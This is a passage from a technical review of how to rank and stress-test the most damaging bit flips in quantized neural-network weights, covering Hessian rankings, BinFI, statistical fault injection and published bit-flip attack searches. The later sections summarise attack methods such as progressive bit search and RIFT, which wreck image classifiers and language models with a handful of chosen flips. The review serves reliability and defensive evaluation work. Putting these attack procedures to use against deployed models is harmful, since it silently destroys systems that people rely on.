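The sign bits alone make up 16.7% of the list. The Hessian order had to continue to 18% to cover the worst 81 bits, so at least one of them must be a second bit. A bit-first list therefore has to include all the sign bits before it reaches that bit, so no weight score could have reduced the figure below 16.7%. With the Hessian score, the last of these second bits came about 170 places into their group of 2,120, which is a good result. Most of the gap between 0.6% and 18% therefore comes from listing the bits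 by position first. Mixing the bit positions, as the last section described, is the obvious way to reduce it.

For a stress test with k flips, a more informative measure is how many of the true worst k bits are among the first k in the list. A list with 80 of the worst 81 bits at the top and the last one far down would fail the all-or-nothing test but still make a good stress test.

On this measure, the gradient did better than the Hessian for ECON-T Medium over most of the range from the worst 1% upwards, while the Hessian did better on the small and large networks. The gradient also had slightly higher rank correlations for the two lowest bit positions of ECON-T Medium. A leftover slope would be expected to help there, but the margins of 0.01 and 0.02 are too small to confirm that explanation. Plain MSB-to-LSB order came last of the three on the ECON-T networks but did quite well on CIFAR-10,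 consistent with its correlations there.

### BinFI

BinFI uses binary search to find the boundary between sensitive and harmless bits in each stored value. It assumes that every bit above a sensitive bit is also sensitive. If only the top two bits of a 6-bit weight are sensitive, BinFI can classify all six bits with two tests. It first tests the third bit from the top, finds it harmless and treats the three bits below it as harmless too. It then tests the second bit, finds it sensitive and infers that the sign bit above it is also sensitive.

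Weng and colleagues applied BinFI, which was designed for the outputs of a network's layers, to weights. On ECON-T Medium it finished after about 6,000 flips, just under three per weight, and missed 676 of the 8,080 sensitive bits. The manuscript reports this as 5%, which is the share of all bits; the share of sensitive bits is 8.4%. BinFI misses sensitive bits when the assumption fails. If a ReLU masks the bit that BinFI tests, BinFI classifies all the lower bits as harmless without testing them.

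To capture the worst 1% of bits on ECON-T Medium, BinFI had to flip about 41% of the bits, compared with 18% for the Hessian order. Beyond the worst 15%, BinFI failed because it had missed at least one of the required bits. On ECON-T Large, the Hessian order was better up to the worst 10%, BinFI was better from there to 20%, and then BinFI failed. BinFI did best where most bits are sensitive. On ECON-T Small, it did better than the oracle beyond the worst 50%. This is possible only because the comparison credits BinFI with the bits it infers as well as those it flips, while the oracle gets credit for one bit per flip.

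The comparison puts BinFI at a disadvantage in two ways. BinFI has no rule for which weights to search first, so Weng and colleagues searched them in stored order, and a list of the worst bits depends heavily on that order. BinFI also saves fewer tests when weights are short. A 6-bit weight has seven possible boundaries and takes two or three tests instead of six, while a 32-bit value takes five or six tests instead of 32.

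But crediting BinFI with inferred bits overstates its performance, because it never measures how much damage they do. BinFI might be a reasonable choice for an engineer who needs a yes-or-no map of the sensitive bits, but finding the worst bits would require flipping the inferred ones too. Searching the weights in Hessian order would combine the two methods, and Weng and colleagues suggest that looking for the boundary within each weight could improve the ranking.

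### Statistical fault injection

Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, set out to estimate how often faults cause failures in each layer and at each bit position. Weng and colleagues call the method StatFI. For each combination of layer and position, it draws a random sample of size

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2\,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}},$$

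where N is the number of possible faults in that group, e the margin of error, t a constant set by the confidence level (about 2.58 for 99%) and p the assumed chance that a fault causes a failure. The "data-unaware" version sets p to 0.5 everywhere, which gives the largest samples. The "data-aware" version gives each position its own p, from 0 where a flip changes the weights least on average to 0.5 where it changes them most.

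Ruospo and colleagues checked the estimates on two float32 image classifiers by injecting every possible stuck-at fault, which permanently holds a bit at 0 or 1. Testing all 17.2 million faults in ResNet-20 took about 37 days, and testing all 141 million in MobileNetV2 took about 54. The method works very well for its own purpose. The data-aware samples contained only 1.21% of the faults for ResNet-20 and 0.55% for MobileNetV2, with average margins of error of 0.08% and 0.008%.

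It did worst in the comparison by Weng and colleagues. The data-unaware version missed 5% of the sensitive bits on ECON-T Small, 35% on ECON-T Large and 76% on CIFAR-10. The data-aware version missed 37% on ECON-T Small.

The sample sizes alone explain the results on ECON-T Small, because every bit in that model is sensitive and any bit left out of the sample is a miss. With a 1% margin and 99% confidence, the data-unaware formula picks 965 of the 1,024 weights at each bit position in the first layer and 252 of the 256 in the second, which leaves out 5% of the bits. In the data-aware version, p roughly halves from each position to the next and reaches zero at the LSB, so the method tests no LSBs. Over the eight positions, it leaves out 37% of the bits, and both figures match the reported misses.

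A random sample is also very unlikely to contain all the worst bits. The worst 1% of ECON-T Small is 102 bits, and a random sample of 95% of the bits has about a one in 190 chance of including all of them. The data-unaware version did include them all after flipping 80% of the bits, perhaps because many of the worst bits are in the second layer, which it samples almost completely. In every other case, neither version's sample contained all of the worst 1%.

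Weng and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the number format, since a bit flip can change a float32 weight enormously but not a short fixed-point weight. This puts the data-aware version at a disadvantage because it was tuned to float32. A sampling method made for fixed-point weights, such as SFI4NN, should avoid this problem. But any random sample leaves bits out by design, which reduces the computation needed to estimate failure rates. For a list of the worst bits, the gradient, the layer order and PrioriFI are more informative comparisons.

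## Flipping the top-ranked bits together as a stress test

The stress test flips the first k bits of the ranked list together and measures the error of the damaged network. The exhaustive tests in the last section flip only one bit at a time. Baldi and colleagues use the stress test to simulate worst-case scenarios for two scientific sensing networks.

Each value of k needs only one run over the test inputs, however large the network is. Interpreting the result is harder, because flipping k bits together can do much more or much less harm than the sum of the harm from flipping each one alone.

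### Running the test

1. Fix the fault model.
2. Choose the values of k.
3. Train several copies of the network from different random starts and rank the bits of each copy separately.
4. Flip the first k bits of a copy's list, all at once, in the stored form of the weights.
5. Run the damaged copy on inputs that played no part in the ranking, and record the error that matters in use (the EMD for ECON-T), not the training loss.
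6. Restore the bits, then repeat for the other values of k and the other copies.
7. Repeat the whole test with k bits drawn at random, and again with k MSBs drawn at random.

The flips have to go into the stored fixed-point or integer weights, not into the precise copies that training software keeps.

Each trained copy needs its own ranking because a dangerous bit in one copy may be harmless in another. Baldi and colleagues found limited similarity between the outputs of separate copies trained without regularisation (extra terms in the training loss that discourage certain kinds of solution). The similarity tended to fall as precision rose.

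With 20,000 inputs, ten values of k and five copies, testing the top-ranked flips takes 50 runs, or a million forward passes. Testing 99 random sets of each kind for every k and copy takes another 9,900 runs, or 198 million passes, so nearly all the computation goes into the comparisons. Using 99 sets is convenient because a list no better than chance would beat all of them only about once in a hundred tries. An engineer without enough computing time for that many runs could test random sets at only two or three values of k.

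The comparison with random MSBs matters more than the comparison with random bits, which are too easy to beat. In the 6-bit ECON-T network that Weng and colleagues tested exhaustively, flipping a single bit changed the EMD by 0.0193 on average for sign bits and by 0.0045 on average across all bits. A bit-first list starts with sign bits, so it should do roughly four times as much harm as random flips even if its weight scores are pure noise. If k is no larger than the number of weights, a bit-first list and a random set of MSBs differ only in which weights they hit, so any difference in harm comes from the weight score.

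### Choosing k

For radiation, k follows from the fault rate and the time between reloads. Weng and colleagues' figures give 960 expected flips per four-hour period for an unprotected ECON-T chip. If the flips are independent, the standard deviation is about 31, so a test should use a k of about 1,060 to cover all but one in a thousand periods. The real chip corrects flips by majority vote, so a k between 1 and 5 is more realistic for the few that might get past the vote. For an attack, k is the number of bits the attacker can flip.

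Testing several values of k, the number of bits flipped together, is better than testing only one. The series could be 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, up to the largest k that the fault model allows. The result for k = 1 is easy to check against single-bit tests. At large k, the error stops rising once the output is useless. The engineer can find this ceiling in advance by replacing the encoder's output with a constant and measuring the EMD. Two networks that have reached their ceilings look equally fragile, even if one got there after three flips and the other after three hundred.

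The same k is a different share of the bits in networks with different precisions. Five flips are 0.073% of the bits in an ECON-T encoder with 2,288 three-bit weights, but 0.018% with twelve-bit weights. Radiation hits each stored bit about equally often, so the twelve-bit version would collect four times as many flips in the same time. A fixed k suits an attacker who can flip a fixed number of bits, but for radiation, k should grow with the number of bits.

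### When flips reinforce or cancel each other

The toy loss from the earlier sections shows how far joint harm can depart from single-bit harm. Its trained weights are 0.5, −0.25 and 0.75, and a and b are the sign bit and second bit of each weight. The table gives the exact rise in loss for five of the 66 possible pairs of flips:

| Bits flipped | Which list starts with them | Change in the three weights | Sum of separate harms | Joint harm |
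|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, 2a | bit-first, by curvature | −1, +1, 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1a, 3a | bit-first, by FKeras score with r = 3 | −1, 0, −1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1a, 1b | weight-first, by either score | −1.5, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 2a, 2b | weight-first by curvature, if weight 2 wins the tie | 0, +0.5, 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1a, 2b | none of these | −1, −0.5, 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The worst pair is 1a and 1b, which raises the loss by 4.5 when both bits are flipped. Bits 1a and 2a do the most harm individually, but flipping them together raises the loss by only 2.0, no more than flipping either one alone and less than the 2.27 average for a random pair of sign bits. The bits here are ranked by the actual harm each does alone, so a better score for individual weights couldn't have helped.

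The second-order approximation explains the difference. For a set of flips, where flip b changes weight j(b) by Δ_b, the rise in loss near a minimum is approximately

$$\sum_b \tfrac{1}{2} H_{j(b)j(b)}\,\Delta_b^2 \;+\; \sum_{b<c} H_{j(b)j(c)}\,\Delta_b\,\Delta_c.$$

The left-hand sum adds the separate harms. The right-hand sum has one interaction term for every pair of flips, and each term can be positive or negative. For 1a and 2a, the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian is 2 and the weights move by −1 and +1, so the interaction is −2 and cancels half the separate harms. For 1a and 3a, the off-diagonal entry is zero, so the harms add.

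When both flips hit the same weight, their interaction is that weight's curvature times the two changes. Flipping bits 1a and 1b lowers weight 1 by 1 and 0.5 respectively, so their interaction is 4 × (−1) × (−0.5) = +2. In weight 2, flipping the sign bit raises the weight by 1 and flipping the second bit lowers it by 0.5, so the interaction is −2. Weights 1 and 2 have the same curvature, so in a weight-first list sorted by curvature, the test result is 4.5 or 0.5 depending only on the tie-breaking rule.

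The direction of a flip depends on the stored bit, so the signs of the trained weights matter too. If weight 2 were +0.25 at the minimum instead of −0.25, with the same Hessian, flipping its sign bit would lower the weight. Flipping either sign bit alone would still raise the loss by 2, so single-bit tests can't distinguish the two networks, but flipping 1a and 2a together would raise the loss by 6.

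The eigenpairs from the ranking step give a quick estimate of the joint harm:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot\delta)^2,$$

where δ is the total change in the weights. For 1a and 2a, δ is (−1, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to the sharpest direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2. All of the movement goes along the direction with eigenvalue 2, which gives a harm of 2. An engineer can compute this number in a moment before running the network. If it is far below the sum of the separate estimates, the flips in the list largely cancel and the test is a weak one.

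Adding flips can also reduce the harm. Flipping the top k bits of the bit-first list sorted by curvature raises the loss by 2, 2, 2.4, 3.9, 3.9 and 4.4 for k = 1 to 6, but by only 3.3 for k = 7. Flipping all twelve bits raises it by 3.0, less than the worst pair does. In two's complement, flipping every bit of a weight w turns it into −w minus one LSB, so a weight near zero hardly changes. Flipping all six bits of a 6-bit weight of zero changes it to −1/16, while flipping only the sign bit changes it to −2.

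If the fault model allows up to k flips, the figure to report is the largest error measured with k or fewer flips.

How much cancellation happens in a real network is less clear. Five flips have ten interaction terms and 960 flips have 460,320, so the interactions could easily outweigh the separate harms. In Weng and colleagues' trials with 960 random flips and no protected bits, 13.4% apparently ended without an error, although about 610 of the flips in a typical trial hit bits that are harmful alone. Weng and colleagues don't define an error for these trials. If an error is any rise in EMD above the fault-free value, as in their single-bit tests, several hundred harmful flips must have offset each other completely in about one trial out of seven, which would suggest strong cancellation. A more lenient threshold would explain the figure without any cancellation.

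### What to report

Someone else should be able to repeat the test and judge how hard it was. That takes:

- the fault model and the number format, including any scale factors
- the loss, the data and the value of r behind the ranking, and whether the sort used absolute values
- whether the list is bit-first or weight-first, and how it breaks ties
- the error without faults, the error after the flips and the ceiling
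- the results for each trained copy
- the results for random bits and random MSBs at the same k

Results should list the error without faults separately, because a network that starts out worse may show a smaller rise in error. Suppose five flips raise one network's EMD from 1.0 to 1.8 and another's from 1.5 to 2.0. The second network has the smaller rise but the larger final error, and readers need the figures before and after the flips to see both. The average over copies also isn't enough for a worst-case test, which should report one copy's collapse even if the other two still work.

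### Five flips in two sensing networks

Baldi and colleagues give the fullest published example of the test, on two networks. The first is the ECON-T encoder, which has 2,288 parameters by their count. The second is a convolutional network for a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. This network uses images from a high-speed camera to estimate the amplitude and phase of an instability in the plasma, so that a controller can adjust the magnetic coils and prevent damage to the machine. They tested only the amplitude estimate, since convolutional networks aren't the best method for predicting a phase that wraps around from π to −π.

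They trained each network at precisions from 3 to 12 bits per weight, in three versions. The baseline had no regularisation. Jacobian regularisation penalises the derivatives of the output with respect to the input, so that small changes in the input have little effect. Orthogonal regularisation adds a penalty

$$c\,\lVert W^{\top}W - I\rVert_F$$

for each weight matrix W, where I is the identity matrix, c sets the strength of the penalty and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. It pushes the columns of W towards unit length and right angles to each other. Neither method simulates bit flips during training. They trained every version three times at each precision and averaged the results. If they used every whole number of bits from 3 to 12, that makes 180 trained networks.

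They then flipped the five top-ranked bits in each network. This severely damaged performance, which they attribute to the networks' small size. The ECON-T encoder was more robust at low precision, except at extreme settings such as 3 or 4 bits, where rounding had already degraded it, whereas the fusion network lost less performance as its precision increased.

Orthogonal regularisation made the ECON-T encoder more robust to the flips at most precisions, but it also worsened performance on clean data, perhaps too much for some uses. Jacobian regularisation barely affected performance on clean data but improved robustness less. Baldi and colleagues attribute the fusion network's results partly to the baseline's flatter minima, which suggests that regularisation gave this network little protection against flips.

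Before relying on the FKeras ranking, the researchers compared flipping its top-ranked bits with flipping random bits in the baseline ECON-T encoder. They plotted error against the number of flips for both methods and reported that flipping the single top-ranked bit did significantly more damage than flipping 100 random bits.

This is better evidence for the ranking than it may seem. In a 6-bit network, about 17 of 100 random flips hit sign bits. If harms added, 100 random flips in Weng and colleagues' network would raise the EMD by about 0.45, as much as flipping 23 average sign bits. An arbitrary sign bit would probably not have been enough, so the one chosen by weight score must have been unusually harmful. Cancellation among the random flips might account for part of the gap, and a comparison with random MSBs would have shown how much the score contributed. The evidence also concerns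 only the top-ranked bit, whereas the main experiment flips five bits together, and their joint harm also depends on how the flips interact.

The code is public, so others could add the missing comparison for ECON-T. PyPI's *PyLandscape* page has a download link for the ECON-T data and commands for training and testing three models at a time. It lists the fusion data only as "Soon available!", so outsiders can't yet repeat that half of the study from the release.

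### Do flatter minima explain the results?

Baldi and colleagues explain the results with two properties of the loss surface. One is the Hessian trace, a measure of curvature at the trained weights. The other is mode connectivity, which shows whether a barrier of high loss separates two trained copies. To compute it, they join the copies by a curved path through the space of possible weights, train the path so that the loss along it stays low, and sample the loss at 60 points. If θ′ and θ″ are the two copies and θ* is the point on the path whose loss differs most from the average of theirs, the mode connectivity is

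$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[L(\theta') + L(\theta'')\right] - L(\theta^{*}).$$

A clearly negative value means that there is a barrier. A value near zero means that the copies are well connected, and a positive value means that training missed better minima. As precision rises, the measurements change as follows:

| | ECON-T encoder | Fusion network |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the five flips | grows | shrinks |
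| Hessian trace, from 5 bits upwards | rises | rises |
| Barriers between trained copies | grow | shrink |

For ECON-T, curvature, barriers and harm all rise together, so the flatness explanation holds. For the fusion network, only the barriers fit it. The network's minima get sharper from 5 bits upwards while the flips do less harm, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Baldi and colleagues nevertheless describe the fusion result as consistent with the trends in both measures. The Hessian trace fits their comparison between the baseline and the regularised versions, but not the effect of precision.

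The trace is also a questionable predictor for this particular test. If every sign-bit flip moves its weight by Δ, the average estimated harm of one such flip, over n weights, is

$$\frac{\Delta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{2n}.$$

The Hessian trace predicts the average harm from flipping a random sign bit, but the harm from flipping five chosen bits depends on the largest curvatures and the interactions between the flipped weights. Two networks with the same trace can therefore differ greatly in the harm from chosen flips if one spreads its curvature evenly and the other concentrates it in a few weights.

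Loss plots also suggest that the trace misses something in the fusion network. When Baldi and colleagues plotted the loss along the top eigenvector, the low-precision versions had sharper and more jagged minima than the high-precision ones, although the trace indicates the opposite. The trace describes the loss surface at a single point, while the plot covers a range of distances from that point. A sign-bit flip changes a weight by a large amount, so the plot may be the better guide to its effect.

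Barriers fit the results for both networks, but the argument connecting them to bit flips is loose. Baldi and colleagues argue that a weight change is likely to do less harm if the surrounding region has no barriers. But they measure barriers along a curved path trained to keep the loss low, whereas a bit flip moves the network straight along one weight's axis. With only two networks and two measures of the loss surface, it isn't surprising that one measure fits both. Baldi and colleagues wrote in their 2024 paper on edge hardware that the extent of the correlation between robustness and loss-surface measures, and any causal link, still had to be understood, and the 2025 results leave the causal question open.

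### Does the test treat every precision alike?

Comparing precisions assumes that the ranking works equally well at each one. If it works worse at low precision, the damage from the five chosen bits will fall further below that from the worst five, and the low-precision networks will look more robust than they are. That would produce the ECON-T result without any real difference in robustness. This is plausible because ECON-T's loss surface is very jagged at 2 bits, and curvature at one point is a poor guide to the shape of a jagged surface. For the same problem to explain the fusion result, the ranking would have to get worse as precision rises.

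No published measurement settles this. Weng and colleagues report similar rank correlations for MSBs across their three ECON-T networks, but the networks differ in size and layers as well as precision, so the figures don't isolate the effect of precision.

The size of the flips seems to be a smaller problem. In integer formats, a common scheme maps the largest weight in a layer to the largest storable number. Under this scheme, a sign-bit flip moves a weight by 1.33 times that largest weight at 3 bits, and by almost the largest weight at 12 bits. The flips are larger at low precision, so their size can't explain why low-precision ECON-T networks did better. This reasoning assumes a bit-first list. If Baldi and colleagues used weight-first order, which their description doesn't rule out, the test changes with precision, because the five flips hit two weights at 3 or 4 bits and one at higher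 precisions.

Using the Hessian both to choose the bits and to explain the harm could also make curvature appear to explain robustness when it doesn't. Suppose two networks can each be ruined by flipping one sign bit. In the first, the bit belongs to a high-curvature weight, so it ranks first and the test flips it. In the second, the bit belongs to a weight feeding a ReLU unit that is off on the test inputs, so its curvature is zero and it ranks last. The test measures severe harm in the first network, which also has the larger Hessian trace, and little in the second, even though the two are equally fragile.

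In the fusion network, the harm went down while the trace went up, which is some evidence that this bias isn't overwhelming. Input noise is also a partial check, since it isn't chosen using the Hessian. Both networks were more robust to noisy inputs at low precision, and orthogonal regularisation helped ECON-T against noise as it did against flips. This makes it more likely that low-precision ECON-T networks really are more robust. But the fusion network withstood noise better at low precision and flips better at high precision, so robustness to one doesn't guarantee robustness to the other.

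Two experiments would address both worries. The simpler one is to flip five randomly chosen sign bits at each precision, repeat this many times with new random choices, and see whether the trends remain. The other is to flip every sign bit of every ECON-T network, one at a time, and check the ranking against the results. With 20,000 inputs and 90 networks, this would take about 4.1 billion forward passes, not much more than the 3.8 billion needed for an exhaustive test of the CIFAR-10 network.

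### A lower bound on the worst case

Let D(S) be the measured rise in error when the bits in set S flip together, and let S_k be the first k bits of the list. Then

$$D(S_k) \;\le\; \max_{|S|\le k} D(S).$$

The inequality holds because S_k is one of the sets on the right-hand side. It doesn't depend on the Hessian, the quadratic approximation or the quality of the ranking, so a buggy ranking still gives a valid lower bound, though a looser one. The random sets also give lower bounds, so the engineer should report the largest harm from any set tested, even if a random set caused it.

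A failed test is therefore conclusive within its fault model. If flipping the five top-ranked bits ruins the network on the test inputs, those bits prove that five flips can ruin it. A pass is much weaker evidence, because a different set of the same number of bits may do more damage. In the toy example, an engineer who could tolerate a loss increase of 3 would pass the network after flipping 1a and 2a, although flipping 1a and 1b raises the loss by 4.5.

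This asymmetry also means that a poor ranking makes the network look more reliable than it is, because flipping the bits it selects does less harm. Passing the test is weak evidence of reliability unless flipping the top-ranked bits did clearly more harm than flipping random MSBs.

Comparing two networks by their lower bounds has the same weakness. In the toy loss, moving the minimum so that weight 2 is +0.25 instead of −0.25 raises the harm from flipping 1a and 2a from 2 to 6. The test makes the original network look three times as robust as the altered one, but the worst pair actually does harm of 4.5 in the original and 6 in the altered one. Baldi and colleagues compare networks across precisions in this way, so their trends show how the networks responded to five particular flips and only suggest how their worst cases compare.

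Searching for more harmful sets can raise the lower bound, as in the attack that *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations in Machine Learning* (2026) describes, which flips the most sensitive bit and then repeats the search on the damaged network. But showing that a network is safe requires an upper bound, and no number of tested sets provides one short of testing them all. Curvature appears to offer a shortcut, because in the quadratic approximation a change δ near a minimum can raise the loss by at most

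$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_1\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2,$$

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. The real network doesn't have to obey this limit. In the earlier example of a ReLU unit that is off, the curvature is zero, so the formula allows no harm at all, yet flipping the sign bit raises the loss by 0.56.

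## How close the test comes to the worst case

The harm from flipping the top k bits is a lower bound on the worst case, and this bound can be loose for two reasons. The Hessian estimate of the harm from a single flip can be wrong, and even a perfect ranking of single bits doesn't account for how flips combine. Researchers who study deliberate attacks address the second problem with searches that choose each flip with the earlier ones already in place. Their simulations give some idea of how much damage a fixed list can miss.

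### Progressive bit search

The standard method comes from Rakin, He and Fan, in *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019). It builds a damaging set one bit at a time:

1. Run a batch of inputs and compute the slope of the loss with respect to every bit.
2. In each layer, take the bit with the steepest slope, flip it if the slope predicts a rise in loss, measure the loss and restore the bit.
3. Keep the flip from the layer where the measured loss was highest.
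4. Recompute the slopes in the damaged network and go back to step 2.

The search needs the weights and a batch of 128 or 256 images, but no labels, because it uses the intact network's outputs as targets. On an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, an image classifier with 93 million weight bits, flipping 13 bits chosen by the search reduced accuracy from about 70% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among a thousand classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Two larger classifiers, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, each needed 11 chosen flips to fall to the level of random guessing.

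As before, a gradient counts as two forward passes per input, and each trial flip counts as one. ECON-T has two layers, so each step of the search would need one gradient and two trial flips, or four passes per input. Five flips on 20,000 inputs would take 400,000 passes, far fewer than the 80 million for ten slowly converging eigenpairs. At k = 960, the search would take 77 million, about the same as the eigenpairs. The Hessian list takes the same number of passes whatever k is, so it needs fewer than the search only when k is large or the network has many layers.

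### Why recomputing catches interactions

Suppose that the flips so far have moved the weights by δ from a minimum. In the quadratic approximation, the slopes there are Hδ, so one more flip, which moves weight j by Δ, raises the loss by

$$\Delta\,(H\delta)_j + \tfrac{1}{2}H_{jj}\,\Delta^2.$$

The first term is the sum of the new flip's interactions with all the earlier flips, and the second is the harm the new flip would do alone. Backpropagation can compute the (Hδ)ⱼ in the first term for every weight at once, without computing the Hessian.

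In the toy loss, flipping 1a (the sign bit of weight 1) changes the slopes to (−4, −2, 0). Flipping 1b as well lowers weight 1 by another 0.5, and its interaction with 1a adds 2 to the 0.5 by which 1b alone raises the loss. Flipping 2a instead raises weight 2 by 1, and its interaction with 1a is −2, which cancels the entire increase in loss that 2a causes alone. The fixed curvature ranking still picks 2a, while a search that recomputes after the first flip picks 1b and finds the worst pair.

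Recomputing doesn't guarantee the worst set, though. Bits 1a and 2a tie for the first flip, and the result depends on which one the search happens to take. The table assumes a thorough search that tries every remaining bit at each step:

| k | Fixed list by curvature | Search starting with 1a | Search starting with 2a | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
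| 4 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.9 |

From the unlucky start, the search ends up below the fixed list at k = 4. Something similar happens in real networks. Rakin and colleagues ran their search five times on an 8-bit, 32-layer classifier, changing only the random batch of images. The runs needed 8, 9, 12, 13 and 31 flips to reduce its accuracy to random guessing, so the longest run missed a set of 8 flips that would have been enough.

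The search's first choice is probably its weakest, because the slopes at the trained weights are close to zero and are a poor guide to the effect of a large flip. Curvature could be most useful for that choice. After the first flip, the search has an advantage because it measures slopes in the damaged network. If an earlier flip has switched on a ReLU unit that was off, the new slopes include the unit's effect, which the Hessian at the original weights misses.

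### Evidence that fixed lists fall short

In *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models*, Levy, Benedek and Sharif (2024) flipped the top exponent bit of each weight, one at a time, in a digit classifier with 50,000 float32 weights. This measured the harm of each flip directly, so no weight score could rank the single flips better. They then flipped the most harmful bits together. One flip removed 88% of the original accuracy, 35 flips removed 97%, and 140 flips removed 89%. They attribute the smaller loss at 140 to flips with conflicting effects.

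The decline is real but not very informative. Guessing among ten digits corresponds to an accuracy loss of about 0.9, so the network was useless at every k. The extra flips only raised its accuracy from below chance to chance.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Levy and colleagues flipped 70 bits in total, allowed only flips that kept weights inside their original range, and varied how often they recomputed the slopes:

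| Rounds × flips per round | Accuracy lost, small network | Accuracy lost, VGG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 70 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 2 × 35 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| 5 × 14 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 10 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 14 × 5 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

On VGG, a much larger image classifier, 70 flips did almost no harm when chosen in a single round but ruined the model when the slopes were recomputed ten times. The experiment also excluded very large exponent jumps, which makes it more relevant to fixed-point weights. However, each round puts all its flips in one layer, so some of the added damage may come from spreading the flips over more layers rather than from recomputing the slopes.

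### Searching for combinations

Khalil, Khaliq and Hoque (2026), in *RIFT*, a paper from the DATE conference on chip design, argue that worst-case failures often come from a few "synergistic" bit flips. An 8-bit language model with eight billion weights has about 9 × 10⁵¹ possible sets of five bits, so they narrow the search in two stages. They first score each weight by a mix of its size and its slope:

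$$S_i = \alpha\,\frac{|g_i|}{\lVert g\rVert} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{|w_i|}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where g is the vector of slopes, w the vector of weights and α the share given to the slope. They keep up to a few thousand top-scoring weights. A reinforcement-learning program, which learns from the results of its own trials, then adds weights to the fault set or removes them, flips the MSB of each weight in the set, and measures accuracy after every change.

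Flipping an average of 5.4 bits reduced the accuracy of three language models on multiple-choice questions to 0.25%. For the eight-billion-weight model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, choosing candidates by weight size alone led to sets of 7.1 bits, compared with 6.4 for slope alone and 5.0 for an equal mix of the two. The score used to choose candidates therefore matters even when a search follows, and a Hessian score could be tried at that step.

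The paper also compares how many critical fault scenarios, those that destroy over 90% of accuracy, each method found within 1,000 hours of processor time:

| Method | Scenarios found | Processor hours | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 65.3% | 1,000 | 120,000 |
| Largest weights | 73.8% | 245 | 8,400 |
| Largest slopes | 79.2% | 198 | 6,100 |
| Evolutionary search | 84.6% | 388 | 4,700 |
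| RIFT | 91.7% | 187 | 847 |

These percentages are hard to interpret because a true percentage requires the total number of critical scenarios. Nobody can count that total in a space of 10⁵¹ sets, and Khalil and colleagues don't explain what they used instead. Random flips also found two thirds of the scenarios, which is odd if dangerous combinations are rare.

The printed reward formula is also flawed. It is the error rate divided by the number of flips, with a minus sign. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, this gives −0.30 for one harmless flip and about −0.19 for the reported sets. Minimizing the reward would therefore select the harmless flip over the reported sets, while maximizing it would keep adding harmless flips. The experiments presumably used a different formula.

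The paper also does not establish that the five bits do more harm together than they would separately. That would require flipping them one at a time and showing that their joint harm exceeds the sum of their individual harms, because a few bits that are each very harmful alone could produce the same result.

### Picking the largest weights

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* uses a rule that needs much less computation and works without data or running the network. It sorts only the weights in the first ten layers by absolute value and flips the sign bits of the largest. In convolutional networks, it flips at most one sign bit per kernel (the small grid of weights in a filter).

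The limit of one flip per kernel follows from a short calculation. A kernel's output is the sum of its weights times the pixels under it. If flips reverse the signs of weights wᵢ and wⱼ, the mean squared change in the output is

$$4\left(w_i^2\,\Sigma_{ii} + w_j^2\,\Sigma_{jj} + 2\,w_i w_j\,\Sigma_{ij}\right),$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixels. Take an edge detector with weights of 2 and −2 on its two sides, pixels with variance 1, and a covariance of 0.8 between the two pixels. Reversing one sign changes the output by 16 in mean square, but reversing both changes it by only 6.4. Nearby pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so this kind of cancellation should be common in edge detectors.

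Spreading the flips across kernels avoids pairs whose effects partly cancel, but it also excludes the most damaging pairs. By the same formula, if both weights were 2, reversing both would produce a change of 57.6, compared with a total of 32 from one flip in each of two such kernels.

The layers in which weights are flipped matter at least as much as the size of those weights. In ShuffleNetV2, a classifier whose largest weights are in its later layers, flipping the five largest weights in the whole network reduced accuracy by 0.39% relative to the original, while flipping the five largest in the first ten layers reduced it by 99.8%.

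With one forward and one backward pass on a random input, the study refines the rule by adding a sensitivity term to each weight's size. The comparison with progressive search uses 8-bit image classifiers:

| Network | Progressive search | Largest weights | One-pass version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5 flips, 99.7% | 8 flips, 99.7% | 1 flip, 99.4% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 3 flips, 99.8% | 2 flips, 99.8% | 2 flips, 99.9% |
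| ViT-B/16 | 10 flips, 90.9% | 5 flips, 99.3% | 4 flips, 99.1% |

The percentages are the share of the original accuracy that was lost. On two of the three networks, a rule that doesn't use the loss did more damage per flip than progressive search, which measures the loss at every step, so progressive search can fall well short of the worst case.

### What curvature adds to weight size

The study justifies its rule with the quadratic estimate for a floating-point sign flip, 2Hⱼⱼθⱼ². If the curvatures within a layer are similar, ranking weights by this estimate gives nearly the same order as ranking them by |θⱼ|, so the Hessian adds little to the ranking within that layer.

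That argument fails for two's complement, where the estimate doesn't depend on the weight's size. Large weights could still be more dangerous there, but only if they have larger curvatures.

Results from language models agree with this. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, used five methods to pick 64 bits each in three models with 8-bit two's complement weights. They then flipped every bit alone. The table gives the number of bits, out of 64, that cost at least a tenth of the model's accuracy:

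| Method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weights | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One-pass version | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| GDF, based on unusually large activations | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| AttentionBreaker, an evolutionary search | 64 | 0 | 63 |
| Progressive bit search | 4 | 5 | 45 |

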